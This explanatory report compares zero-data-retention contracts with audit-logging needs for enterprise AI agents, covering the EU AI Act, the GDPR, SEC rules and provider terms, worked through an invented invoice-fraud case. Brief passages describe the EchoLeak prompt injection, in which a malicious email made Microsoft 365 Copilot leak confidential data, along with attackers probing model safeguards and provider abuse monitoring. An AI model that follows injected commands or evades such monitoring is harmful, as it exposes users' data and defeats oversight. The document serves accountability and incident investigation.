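# Zero data retention and audit logs for enterprise AI agents

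## What zero data retention promises and what an agent log records

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the company that runs an AI model, called the provider, does not store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing the request, subject to exceptions stated in the contract. The customer is the organisation that builds or runs an AI system on that model, and EU law usually calls it the deployer. The system is often an agent, which pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. A tool call is a request the agent makes to outside software, such as to read a file, send an email or make a payment.

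Companies want ZDR because their prompts can contain sensitive material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, health data, business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. People who work on AI safety, however, want detailed records of what agents do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, which means authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a task and after it. It advises developers to log the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, its outputs and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. A provider under ZDR discards most of this text.

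By August 2026, two leading providers had taken different approaches to retaining business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required 30-day data retention for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system that it believed would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. OpenAI wrote, without naming Anthropic, that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or with their commitments to the people they serve.

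### Where one request leaves copies

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The bank's software sends the model the agent's instructions, a list of the tools it may use and a record of the steps so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to open the next message in the invoices mailbox. The software runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back for the next step. The model usually carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the bank may send the text of a single invoice to the provider dozens of times before the task ends.

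First, a copy can stay in the bank's own application, which can log every prompt and reply if somebody configures it to. The bank already has the mailbox, the supplier register and the payment system. A ZDR clause does not affect any of this. The same is true of tools that run on the customer's side. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when an agent operates a computer through screenshots, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment and Anthropic does not store them.

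An agent framework usually sits between the application and the model. It is a software library that runs the loop of calls and produces traces, which are step-by-step records for debugging. Where the traces go is set separately from where the prompts go. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, notes that OpenAI's framework sends traces to OpenAI by default. Organisations on a ZDR policy cannot use that tracing, so a bank that wants traces has to send them somewhere else, perhaps to a monitoring company. Anthropic warns that the service the customer chooses then holds the data under its own retention and access rules. A bank that has ZDR with its provider can therefore still have a complete transcript stored at a firm outside the ZDR contract.

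The bank may also buy the model through a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, in which case the host's terms matter as much as the provider's. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* shows how much is left to the customer. A ZDR approval obtained directly from OpenAI does not cover the same models bought through Google. For supported Gemini models, Google may keep cached data derived from the customer's inputs in durable storage for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. When an agent uses ordinary Google Search to ground its answers, Google keeps the queries in its logs for up to three days, and the customer cannot turn this off. Google also offers a feature, off by default, that writes requests and responses to a table in BigQuery, its database service. Google advises customers who want zero data retention to leave the feature off,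 but an investigator would probably ask for that table first.

The clause matters most at the model provider. Anthropic defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after it has returned the response, so the text passes through working memory but is not written to disk. Coverage depends on which features the customer uses. If the bank runs the agent loop itself and only calls the model, the calls qualify. If it uses Anthropic's hosted agent service instead, the session transcripts persist until the bank deletes them. OpenAI also marks its own hosted agents as ineligible. Anthropic does not block ineligible features for most ZDR customers and treats using them as a choice to forgo ZDR for that data, so an engineer could make that choice without knowing it. Coverage also depends on the account. A developer who signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a personal account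 is outside the company's ZDR arrangement. Exceptions for legal duties and flagged misuse also apply.

The outside tools hold the last copies. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and OpenAI states that whatever an agent sends to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy. The bank's negotiated clause therefore covers only one copy of the text, held by the provider or the host that stands in for it, and only for the features that qualify. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025), which compares Salesforce's and Microsoft's products, treats ZDR as something both the application and the model provider must implement.

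### No training, no storage, no human review

A buyer who hears that a provider "does not keep your data" may take it to mean that the provider will not train models on the data, that it will not store the data, or that no employee will read it. OpenAI makes all three promises in a single paragraph about ZDR, which may be part of why people confuse them, but providers also sell them separately.

Microsoft's terms for the models it hosts are a good illustration. Microsoft promises every customer that nobody will train foundation models on prompts and outputs without permission. By default, though, when its software detects signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample of that customer's prompts and outputs, and authorised employees may read them. A customer who checked only the training promise would have missed both facts. Storage and human review can also part company. Under an arrangement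 that OpenAI calls Private Retention, it stores customer content in encrypted form but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, Safety Retention, it may both keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. (A classifier here is a program that scores text for signs of misuse.)

All three promises allow automated checks. Under ZDR, the provider still monitors for abuse by checking requests for violations of its rules while they are in memory. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, so it may still have the result for a request after the text is gone. An invoice agent's requests are unlikely to trigger these classifiers, since paying a supplier is not misuse.

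Customers mostly have to trust a provider's promise not to store their data. Microsoft lets approved customers check the "ContentLogging" setting, which is "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This helps catch clerical errors, but customers still rely on Microsoft to report accurately on its own systems, and the setting does not cover other places where a copy may be stored.

### What goes into an activity log

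An activity log is a time-ordered record of what an agent was told, what it produced and which tools it called. Its entries contain both content and metadata. Content is the text of prompts, outputs and tool arguments (the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool). Metadata is data about the prompts, outputs and tool calls, such as time, account, tool name, size and result code. The following invented extract shows the bank's agent paying an ordinary invoice.

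| Event | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call 11 | 09:14:02; account ap-01; `read_email`; 48 KB; success | Harrow Paper, invoice 7731, £4,120, payable to account ending 2208 |
| Tool call 12 | 09:14:05; account ap-01; `lookup_supplier`; 1 KB; success | Query: Harrow Paper. Result: account ending 2208 |
| Model output | 09:14:08; model version; 6,310 tokens in, 74 out | Account on the invoice matches the register; ask for approval |
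| Tool call 13 | 09:14:09; account ap-01; `request_approval`; approved by m.osei after 41 seconds | Text on the approver's screen: pay £4,120 to Harrow Paper, account ending 2208 |
| Tool call 14 | 09:14:52; account ap-01; `send_payment`; success | Payee, amount, full account number, reference 7731 |

The middle column alone shows that the agent read a message, looked up a supplier, obtained an approval and made a payment within a minute. The amount and the recipient appear only in the right-hand column. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls an action "covered" but not "recoverable" if the log records it without its arguments. The paper also shows formally that if a rule depends on a field the log always omits, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events it contains. Sparse records are nonetheless easy to find in the technical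 literature. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the sample audit record for calls from one agent to another has fields for the task identifier, the time, the two agents, the skill, the permissions, the outcome, the duration and the error code, but none for what the task was.

The table's two columns are less distinct than they look. A file name or web address can reveal a good deal, and contracts classify some data in ways a customer might not expect. OpenAI counts profiles of end users and the schemas that fix the format of a model's output as system data, not customer content. Anthropic caches such schemas separately from messages and tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them.

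A detailed log can also mislead because of what wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a named user's confirmation, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of the permission that the firm's policy required for the email. Anyone who read only the agent's log would have concluded that the email was properly approved. Finding the problem took all three records, each written by a different system.

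Most agents also write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The usual remedy is a tamper-evident log, which lets a later reader detect changes or deletions. Nian and colleagues rank such protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, a log to which software can only add entries, a log in which each entry also carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, and a digitally signed log that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. In their test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed does not seem to be the obstacle. Zhao stresses that a tamper-evident log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find such events, an auditor needs a second record from a source other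 than the agent.

### Who wants the log

At least five parties may want a record of what the bank's agent did:

- The bank's security team wants to stop the damage and repair the cause. It needs full content, quickly, and it can usually get it if the bank kept it.
- The provider's safety team wants to know whether someone is misusing the model, possibly through many accounts at once.
- Regulators want to check the bank's conduct against rules, some of which require logs in the first place.
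- Courts want records whose origin a witness can explain and which the other side has had a chance to inspect.
- Injured third parties, such as a supplier who never received the money, want proof of what happened. They have no contract with the provider and perhaps no right to see anything until they sue.

A log that suits one of these parties can be nearly useless to another. The bank's log, however complete, gives the provider's safety team data on only one customer. OpenAI argues that some serious risks only become visible across several interactions, for instance when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards or coordinates between accounts. Finding them requires cross-session detection, which looks for harmful patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts instead of judging each request alone. For the bank, even complete provider records would lack the payment system's own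 entry. They would include the tool call the model asked for and the result the bank's software reported back.

The supplier has a different problem, because the bank wrote the log and may be at fault. Even if the log is good enough for the bank's engineers, it may not persuade an opponent in court unless an outsider can check that nobody has altered it.

Privacy is in tension with all of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the inputs to each tool with the sensitive fields redacted. This is sensible for most purposes, but in a payment fraud the account number is both a sensitive field and the one that matters most. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how anyone may collect and keep evidence, not as a part of auditability. That definition seems right, but it leaves whoever configures the log to decide the trade-off.

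Several designs try to give each party the information it needs without giving it everyone's text. Under retain-on-flag, the provider discards traffic unless an automated check marks it as suspicious. Tiered retention varies the storage period by model, customer, action or kind of data. A safety signal is a short alert that gives the type and severity of suspected misuse without the underlying text. A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls, so the provider can store data but cannot decrypt it without the customer's permission. In escrow, an independent third party holds records or keys and releases them only under agreed conditions. Confidential computing processes data inside isolated hardware designed to stop even the machine's operator from inspecting it. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running inside that hardware.

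### The invoice agent

The bank's agent can serve as a test case for all of these designs. The example is invented but plausible. *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, reports that more than a third of enterprises have already deployed agents in finance and accounting.

The bank runs the agent on a provider's model under a ZDR contract. Over three days the agent makes 200 tool calls, reading invoices, looking up suppliers and sending payments. At call 140 it pays an invoice into an account that a fraudster has substituted for the supplier's real one. The call returns a success code, and the agent makes the remaining 60 calls. The bank notices the loss 45 days after the payment.

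An investigator then has to find out what records exist, who holds them, who may read them and what they can prove. The questions to put to those records are these:

1. What exactly did the agent send to the payment system at call 140, and did the payment system carry out the same instruction?
2. Where did the false account number come from? It could have been in an email, in an altered entry in the supplier register or in the agent's stored memory, or the model could have made an error. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, points out that manipulated text may exist only briefly before or during a run, and asks investigators to record the origin of all outside data that the agent took in.
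3. Which model version, instructions and tools was the agent using at that moment?
4. Did a person approve the payment, and if so, what was on the screen when they did?
5. Did the agent try something else first? Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email only after a policy check has blocked an earlier version, a history that a list of successful actions would hide.
6. Did the payment break a rule of the bank that was in force that day?
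7. Did the same fraud touch any of the other 199 calls, or other customers of the same provider?
8. Are the surviving records complete, and could anyone have changed them in the 45 days?
9. Who was responsible for the false payment, and can the supplier, who is still waiting for the money, see enough of the evidence to dispute the bank's answer?

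## Proposals and laws that call for logs of agent actions

A provider under ZDR will not have kept the records needed to investigate the bank's false payment, so it matters who else has a reason or a duty to keep them. Researchers have proposed logging for agents since at least 2024. The EU will require logs from some AI systems starting in December 2027, and older record-keeping rules in some industries already cover part of what an agent produces.

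### Proposals to make agents visible

An early proposal came from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They argued that governments and the public need to know who uses agents, where, why and how, and they assessed three measures for finding out:

- An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. It can come with an "agent card" that lists such things as the agent's user, tools and permissions.
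- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can intervene.
- An activity log lets investigators work out afterwards what happened.

The deployer and the company behind each tool, such as a payment service, would both keep logs. Chan and colleagues define the deployer as the company that runs the AI system and serves it to users, which includes a model provider such as OpenAI as well as a firm that sells a product built on OpenAI's model. A deployer's log is better for seeing how a tool's output affected the agent's later behaviour, while a tool provider's log is better for seeing what the tool did, so the bank would want both for call 140.

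The paper argues that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent finishes, because harm can surface later or the user can start a second agent with the same memory to continue the same job. It does not specify a number of days or months. The logs would be more detailed when the risk is higher, ranging from occasional samples to a full record of everything the agent does.

Chan and colleagues consider customers whose contracts rule out logging. They note that some cloud providers already offered businesses such terms, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse, and conclude that monitoring does not require storage. (One of these "no-logging" offers, from Google, still kept logs for 72 hours.) But they acknowledge that monitoring catches only problems that somebody can recognise at the time. A payment to a substituted account looks like any other until somebody compares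 the account number with the real one, so a monitor at the provider would probably have let call 140 through. They list no-logging contracts among the privacy assurances that may conflict with detailed records, without saying how to resolve the conflict.

Chan and colleagues consider the privacy risk serious. If agents take over much of what people do, logs of agents' actions will also show what people do, and they will be easier to collect than records of people acting for themselves because the activity passes through a few companies. Governments or deployers could use the logs for surveillance, so the paper proposes limiting what each reader can see. Some readers would get only aggregate statistics, others would get records without names, and a reader who wanted identifiable records might have to show a compelling need or persuade an independent adjudicator. The paper also suggests data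 trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may use the data.

They worry most about concentrated power when users run agents themselves, on their own or rented hardware, without a deployer. Compute providers could require proof of logging before hosting many agents, and tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers. These requirements work because a few companies control access, but that control also makes the requirements dangerous. Monitoring the customers of the largest compute providers would mean monitoring much of society. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to go to those deployers, however intrusive their logging was. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and the riskiest tools, and they do not advocate adopting any of the three measures immediately.

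*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same lead author, develops the idea of identifiers by proposing ways to tie an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when somebody needs it for legal action, much as internet service providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. If the fraudster had used his own agent to send the false invoice, the bank could have asked such an intermediary whose agent it was.

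The 2025 paper sets no retention period for logs and does not discuss ZDR, but some of its proposals depend on logs. For example, to certify how capable an agent is after its user has modified it, an auditor would probably have to analyse the agent's behaviour log. The paper describes doing this without exposing private data as an open problem. It also warns that a leaked log of activity tied to a persistent identifier can show attackers which agents are worth attacking. Certification by itself also guarantees little. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

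### What an incident investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from three kinds of cause that an investigator would have to tell apart. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are the circumstances of the task, including the tools and any malicious text the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term without claiming that agents have human-like minds.

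The false payment could involve all of these. The fraudster's email would be a contextual factor. Software that lets a payment through without checking the account number against the one in the supplier register would be a system factor. If the model had both numbers in its input and missed the difference, that would be a cognitive error.

To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's replies. They also want timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the identity of the model. They consider the model's written reasoning relevant to all three kinds of cause, although they caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer. Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let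 attackers extract confidential data with a malicious email. Microsoft fixed it, but readers cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and followed them anyway, and those two failures might well need different remedies.

The paper recommends that developers and deployers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires. It doesn't specify a length, but it recommends practices similar to Anthropic's at the time, which were 30 days by default and up to two years for detected violations of Anthropic's rules. Thirty days would have been too short for the bank, which noticed its loss after 45 days. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.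 Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the full ones.

They accept that a fuller investigation may not be possible for ZDR customers, but suggest that providers could at least restrict who is eligible for ZDR, which might reduce misuse. Both remarks seem to assume that only the provider's log matters. A customer that logs its own agent could give an investigator most of the items on the paper's list, even if the provider has deleted its own records. Strict eligibility rules would not have helped the bank, because it is a legitimate customer and was the victim of the fraud. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, notes that business customers' own monitoring tools leave detailed traces.

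*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects developers to build the logging and deployers to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, it expects whoever operates the software that coordinates them to keep the records consistent across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks for identifiers that distinguish two running copies of the same agent. In the bank's log, every entry carries the account name ap-01, so if the bank ran ten copies of the invoice agent under that account, the log would not show which one had paid the fraudster. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the whole chain of permissions behind a call as it stood when the call was made.

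"Audit trail" can also mean a record of a model's development and deployment, rather than a log of tool calls. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of how an organisation trained, tested and deployed a model, and who approved each step. This would help establish which model version the bank was running and who had authorised it. It would not contain call 140 because, as Nian and colleagues point out, it covers events in the model's life cycle and leaves out the agent's individual actions.

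Nian and colleagues also studied what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. They describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of tokens (the units of text that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21 to 24 percent, though the alternatives reached at most 4 percent. Because the signal is in the surviving text, the technique could in principle work for a ZDR customer with no logs. However, it cannot show whether an agent broke a rule, and it would give the bank no new information because only one agent was involved.

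### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's three articles on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI systems in products that EU safety law regulates (Annex I) and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The three articles would normally apply to an agent that ranked job applicants for the bank, but almost certainly not to the bank's invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

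Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The second paragraph, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page, says which events the logs must cover. These are events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and events that support the monitoring the Act requires after the system is on the market and while a deployer is using it.

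Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent hands to another. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that keeping a log does not satisfy the separate duty in Article 14 to design the system so that people can oversee it.

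The EU AI Act requires two parties to keep a high-risk system's logs. Article 19 puts the duty on the system's "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This system provider is often a different company from the provider of the underlying model. Article 26(6) puts a parallel duty on the deployer. Both must keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, can change that minimum. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

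A six-month retention period would have been ample for a fraud that the bank noticed after 45 days, but it may be too short for other attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, for example by planting false entries in its memory, and the earliest logs may be gone before anyone notices.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act and the two retention duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them.

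### Whether the Act conflicts with ZDR

If the bank builds its own agent to rank job applicants and runs it on a model under a ZDR contract, both retention duties apply to it. It is the system provider as well as the deployer, because it puts the agent into service under its own name. If it buys a finished hiring product instead, the vendor is the system provider and the bank is only the deployer. Articles 19 and 26(6) impose no duty in either case on a company that only supplies the model, so that company can delete every prompt without breaching them.

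The Act regulates companies that supply general-purpose models through other articles, which cover documentation and, for the most powerful models, matters such as serious incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the EU's code of practice for these companies recognises that not all information about an incident can be reconstructed afterwards. That is a reason to store some information in advance, but it is not a requirement to keep every customer's prompts.

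ZDR and the Act are therefore usually compatible, provided the bank keeps its own log of prompts and replies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist that takes this approach. Companies using it check whether their hiring system's logs record its requests to external models, the outputs and the model version, so that an investigator can reconstruct the model's contribution. They also check whether they have decided to log only metadata or the full content, a choice the checklist leaves to them. For a hiring agent, metadata alone would probably meet Article 12 poorly, since it is difficult to identify a risk of discrimination from a list of times and result codes. Some vendors sell ready-made logs of prompts and replies. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* describes one example, the audit trail that Salesforce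 keeps in the customer's own account.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which resolves part of the remaining difficulty. A deployer does not breach it by failing to keep a log that exists only on its vendor's servers and that the vendor will not hand over. If the model provider has stored nothing, it has no log for anyone to control.

But the Act does not define control, so it is unclear whether a company may arrange to control no logs. The bank's hiring vendor, for example, might promise its customers ZDR, delete each session after returning the result, and give the bank no way to export a record. Article 12 rules out the simplest version of this, a system that cannot record events. Read literally, though, it requires only the ability to record them, and Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs that the system has generated. A company that switched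 recording off could therefore argue that it had no logs to keep. That argument would defeat the purpose of all three articles, and a regulator would probably reject it, but no court has ruled on the question because the duties do not yet apply.

A promise to store nothing could conflict with Article 19 if a model provider sold a high-risk agent and ran it on its own servers, because the model provider would then also be the system provider. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid this problem because their current ZDR terms exclude their hosted agents.

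Some information is available only to the model provider, such as reasoning it does not show the customer or the result of a safety check. If Article 12 requires such an event to be logged, the customer can log it only if the model provider sends it with the reply. Article 25(4) of the Act partly addresses this by requiring a system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system provider needs to comply. A bank negotiating a ZDR contract for a hiring agent would benefit from including these terms in the same contract.

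### How the GDPR limits logs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how much personal data a company may log. Its principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), restricts personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed number of days. An agent's log will often contain personal data. Even the bank's invoice log includes the name of the employee who approved the payment, and invoices from self-employed suppliers would add more.

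The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A natural reading is that the AI Act creates a legal obligation, which the GDPR accepts as a ground for processing personal data. The GDPR would then govern how much personal data goes into the log, who may read it and how long the company may keep anything beyond the required period. It therefore seems unlikely that a company could delete its hiring logs after a week by citing data minimisation in general. A job applicant could ask the bank to erase her data, but the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

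The AI Act gives the bank no such ground for its invoice agent, so the bank would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, which the GDPR's recitals expressly recognise. It would still have to justify the retention period it chose, and the time invoice fraud takes to surface is a good argument. If suppliers typically start asking about missing money after one or two months, the bank can defend keeping payment records for 90 days or more. Keeping complete mailbox contents for five years would be much harder to defend.

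Some evidence suggests that raw agent logs contain more than anyone intended to record. *Soei* (2026), a study of coding agents, examined 45 sessions from five months of one developer's work. It found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. The developer had written only 44 of these records as prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and tool call arguments, because agents repeat secrets they encounter and pass them into commands.

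The same study built a second log from the same material, using a filter that removed sensitive strings before anything was written to disk. A search of this log found no sensitive strings. The log was tamper-evident and a fifth of the size of the original. The data came from one developer, and a search for known patterns can miss secrets in an unfamiliar form, but the result suggests that a company can often satisfy data minimisation by filtering its log rather than keeping none. The bank's filter, however, would have to leave account numbers in.

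Replacing names with codes offers limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. The GDPR also still treats coded data as personal data when the company holding it can reverse the code, so the bank could not avoid the storage limit this way. ZDR fits these principles well, but only on the provider's side, where it removes a copy that the customer may not need.

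### US broker-dealers and SEC Rule 17a-4

Some industries had strict record-keeping rules long before AI agents. Chan and colleagues' precedents for activity logs include the rules on aircraft flight recorders and the US rules for broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves). For broker-dealers, Rule 17a-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must preserve those records and certain others.

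Under both rules, whether something is a record depends on its content and its role in the business. Neither rule has a category for AI output, so an email to a client is a record whether an employee or an agent wrote it. If the bank had a US brokerage arm that used agents for invoices, client emails and trading, the rules would apply roughly as follows.

| What the agent handles | Why it is a record | Minimum period |
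|---|---|---|
| A supplier's invoice | It is a bill payable that relates to the firm's business | 3 years |
| The payment to the supplier | Cash paid out belongs in the firm's daily record of transactions | 6 years |
| An email to a client about an account | It is a communication sent that relates to the firm's business | 3 years |
| An order to buy or sell securities for a client | The firm must keep a memorandum of each order, executed or not | 3 years |

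The firm must keep all of these in an easily accessible place for the first two years. The rule on communications also covers "any approvals thereof", so the firm must keep any employee's approval of the agent's email to the client.

Prompts, unsent drafts and the model's reasoning are harder to classify. The rule covers copies of all sent communications that relate to the firm's business, including internal ones. A strict reader could count a prompt, because it goes from the firm to an outside company and usually concerns the firm's business. But a prompt is also an instruction to software, and few people would call a database query a communication. A message from the agent asking an employee to approve a trade looks much more like an internal communication. The rule does not settle these cases, so a cautious firm would probably archive the prompts too.

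If the false payment were investigated 45 days later, the brokerage arm would still have the invoice and the payment record. But it might not have the agent's query to the supplier register or the model's reply at that step, which are the entries most likely to show where the false account number came from.

ZDR does not conflict with Rule 17a-4 as long as the firm captures its own copies. Relying on the model provider's copy would be more complicated, because an outside company that maintains required records for a broker-dealer must normally give the SEC a written undertaking about access to them. The broker-dealer would still be responsible for the records.

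The rule is also stricter than the AI Act about the form of the record. A firm that stores records electronically must either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion so that it can recreate the original. The plain log files that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found in most agents would not meet either standard, because a malicious tool can overwrite them.

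## Standard API contracts: short-term abuse logs, exemptions and keeping only flagged traffic

The laws and industry rules that require logs mostly leave the model provider free to delete the bank's prompts, so what the provider keeps depends on its contract with the bank. Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. From 2023, the standard terms let the provider store this traffic for about 30 days to look for misuse, with exemptions for approved customers.

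### The 30-day abuse log

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in. It still keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, replies and metadata such as classifier results for up to 30 days. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or somebody else from harm. Microsoft's early terms were similar. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) reported that Microsoft stored customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days and that its employees reviewed the ones its software flagged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for API traffic.

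If a provider stores text, it can search the past few weeks' traffic for earlier examples of a newly discovered attack. It cannot do this if it only checks requests while they are in memory.

A 30-day log would have expired before the bank noticed its loss, and customers may not have access to these logs anyway. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells models from several companies through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* warns that AWS may keep text for safety review and that customers cannot retrieve this text through the API.

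Some cloud hosts store less by default. Google logs prompts to its ordinary models only when a classifier flags them, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. In early June 2026, AWS still promised in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that Bedrock stored no prompts or outputs and that nobody reviewed them. AWS has since revised the page and now keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models.

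### Terms at five providers

The table compares the current terms, except those for Anthropic's most capable models. These models have had a separate 30-day rule since June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

| Provider | Stored by default for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | How a customer gets an exemption | Features that store data outside ZDR | What the provider may keep regardless |
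|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Not specified, but ZDR rules out staff review | OpenAI approves an organisation, which can then set each project separately | Files, batch jobs, fine-tuning, saved conversations, hosted agents | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Microsoft Azure | A sample of prompts and replies after signs of abuse; no period stated | Automated systems, then authorised employees | "Managed" customers apply for modified abuse monitoring | Saved message histories, uploaded files, batch jobs | No exception for flagged text stated |
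| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised employees | Automatic with a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Google Search and Maps grounding, Deep Research agent, saved sessions | No exception for flagged text stated |
| AWS Bedrock | Depends on the model; for most OpenAI models, flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems, for those OpenAI models | Request through the AWS account team | Saved responses, which the ZDR setting blocks | Images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material |
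| Anthropic | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Not specified | Anthropic approves each organisation separately | Batch jobs, files, code execution, the MCP connector, most hosted agents | Flagged prompts and replies, up to 2 years; classifier results |

Anthropic's default retention is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. But it also calls 30-day storage "standard data retention" there, and on its privacy page it promises deletion within 30 days. A customer without a ZDR agreement should probably assume that Anthropic keeps conversation content for up to 30 days.

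Data retention terms for an OpenAI model can differ depending on where a customer buys it. OpenAI stores all traffic for up to 30 days by default. AWS stores only flagged traffic for the same period. Google Cloud stores everything sent to OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days and keeps the logs in the United States, which could matter to a European bank.

Exemptions often depend on the customer's commercial relationship with the provider. Google exempts customers with a Master Agreement from this logging, but not customers on its online terms. An August 2026 version of Google Cloud's page had an exemption request form, but the current page no longer lists one for ordinary Google models. Microsoft's "managed" customers are those with an account team. According to *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, an older Microsoft page, they also had to have an approved kind of use. These rules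 probably keep out some anonymous abusers, since a fraudster is unlikely to have an account team, but they protect less against an attacker who takes over a large company's account. OpenAI also requires exempt customers to take responsibility for making sure their users follow its policies.

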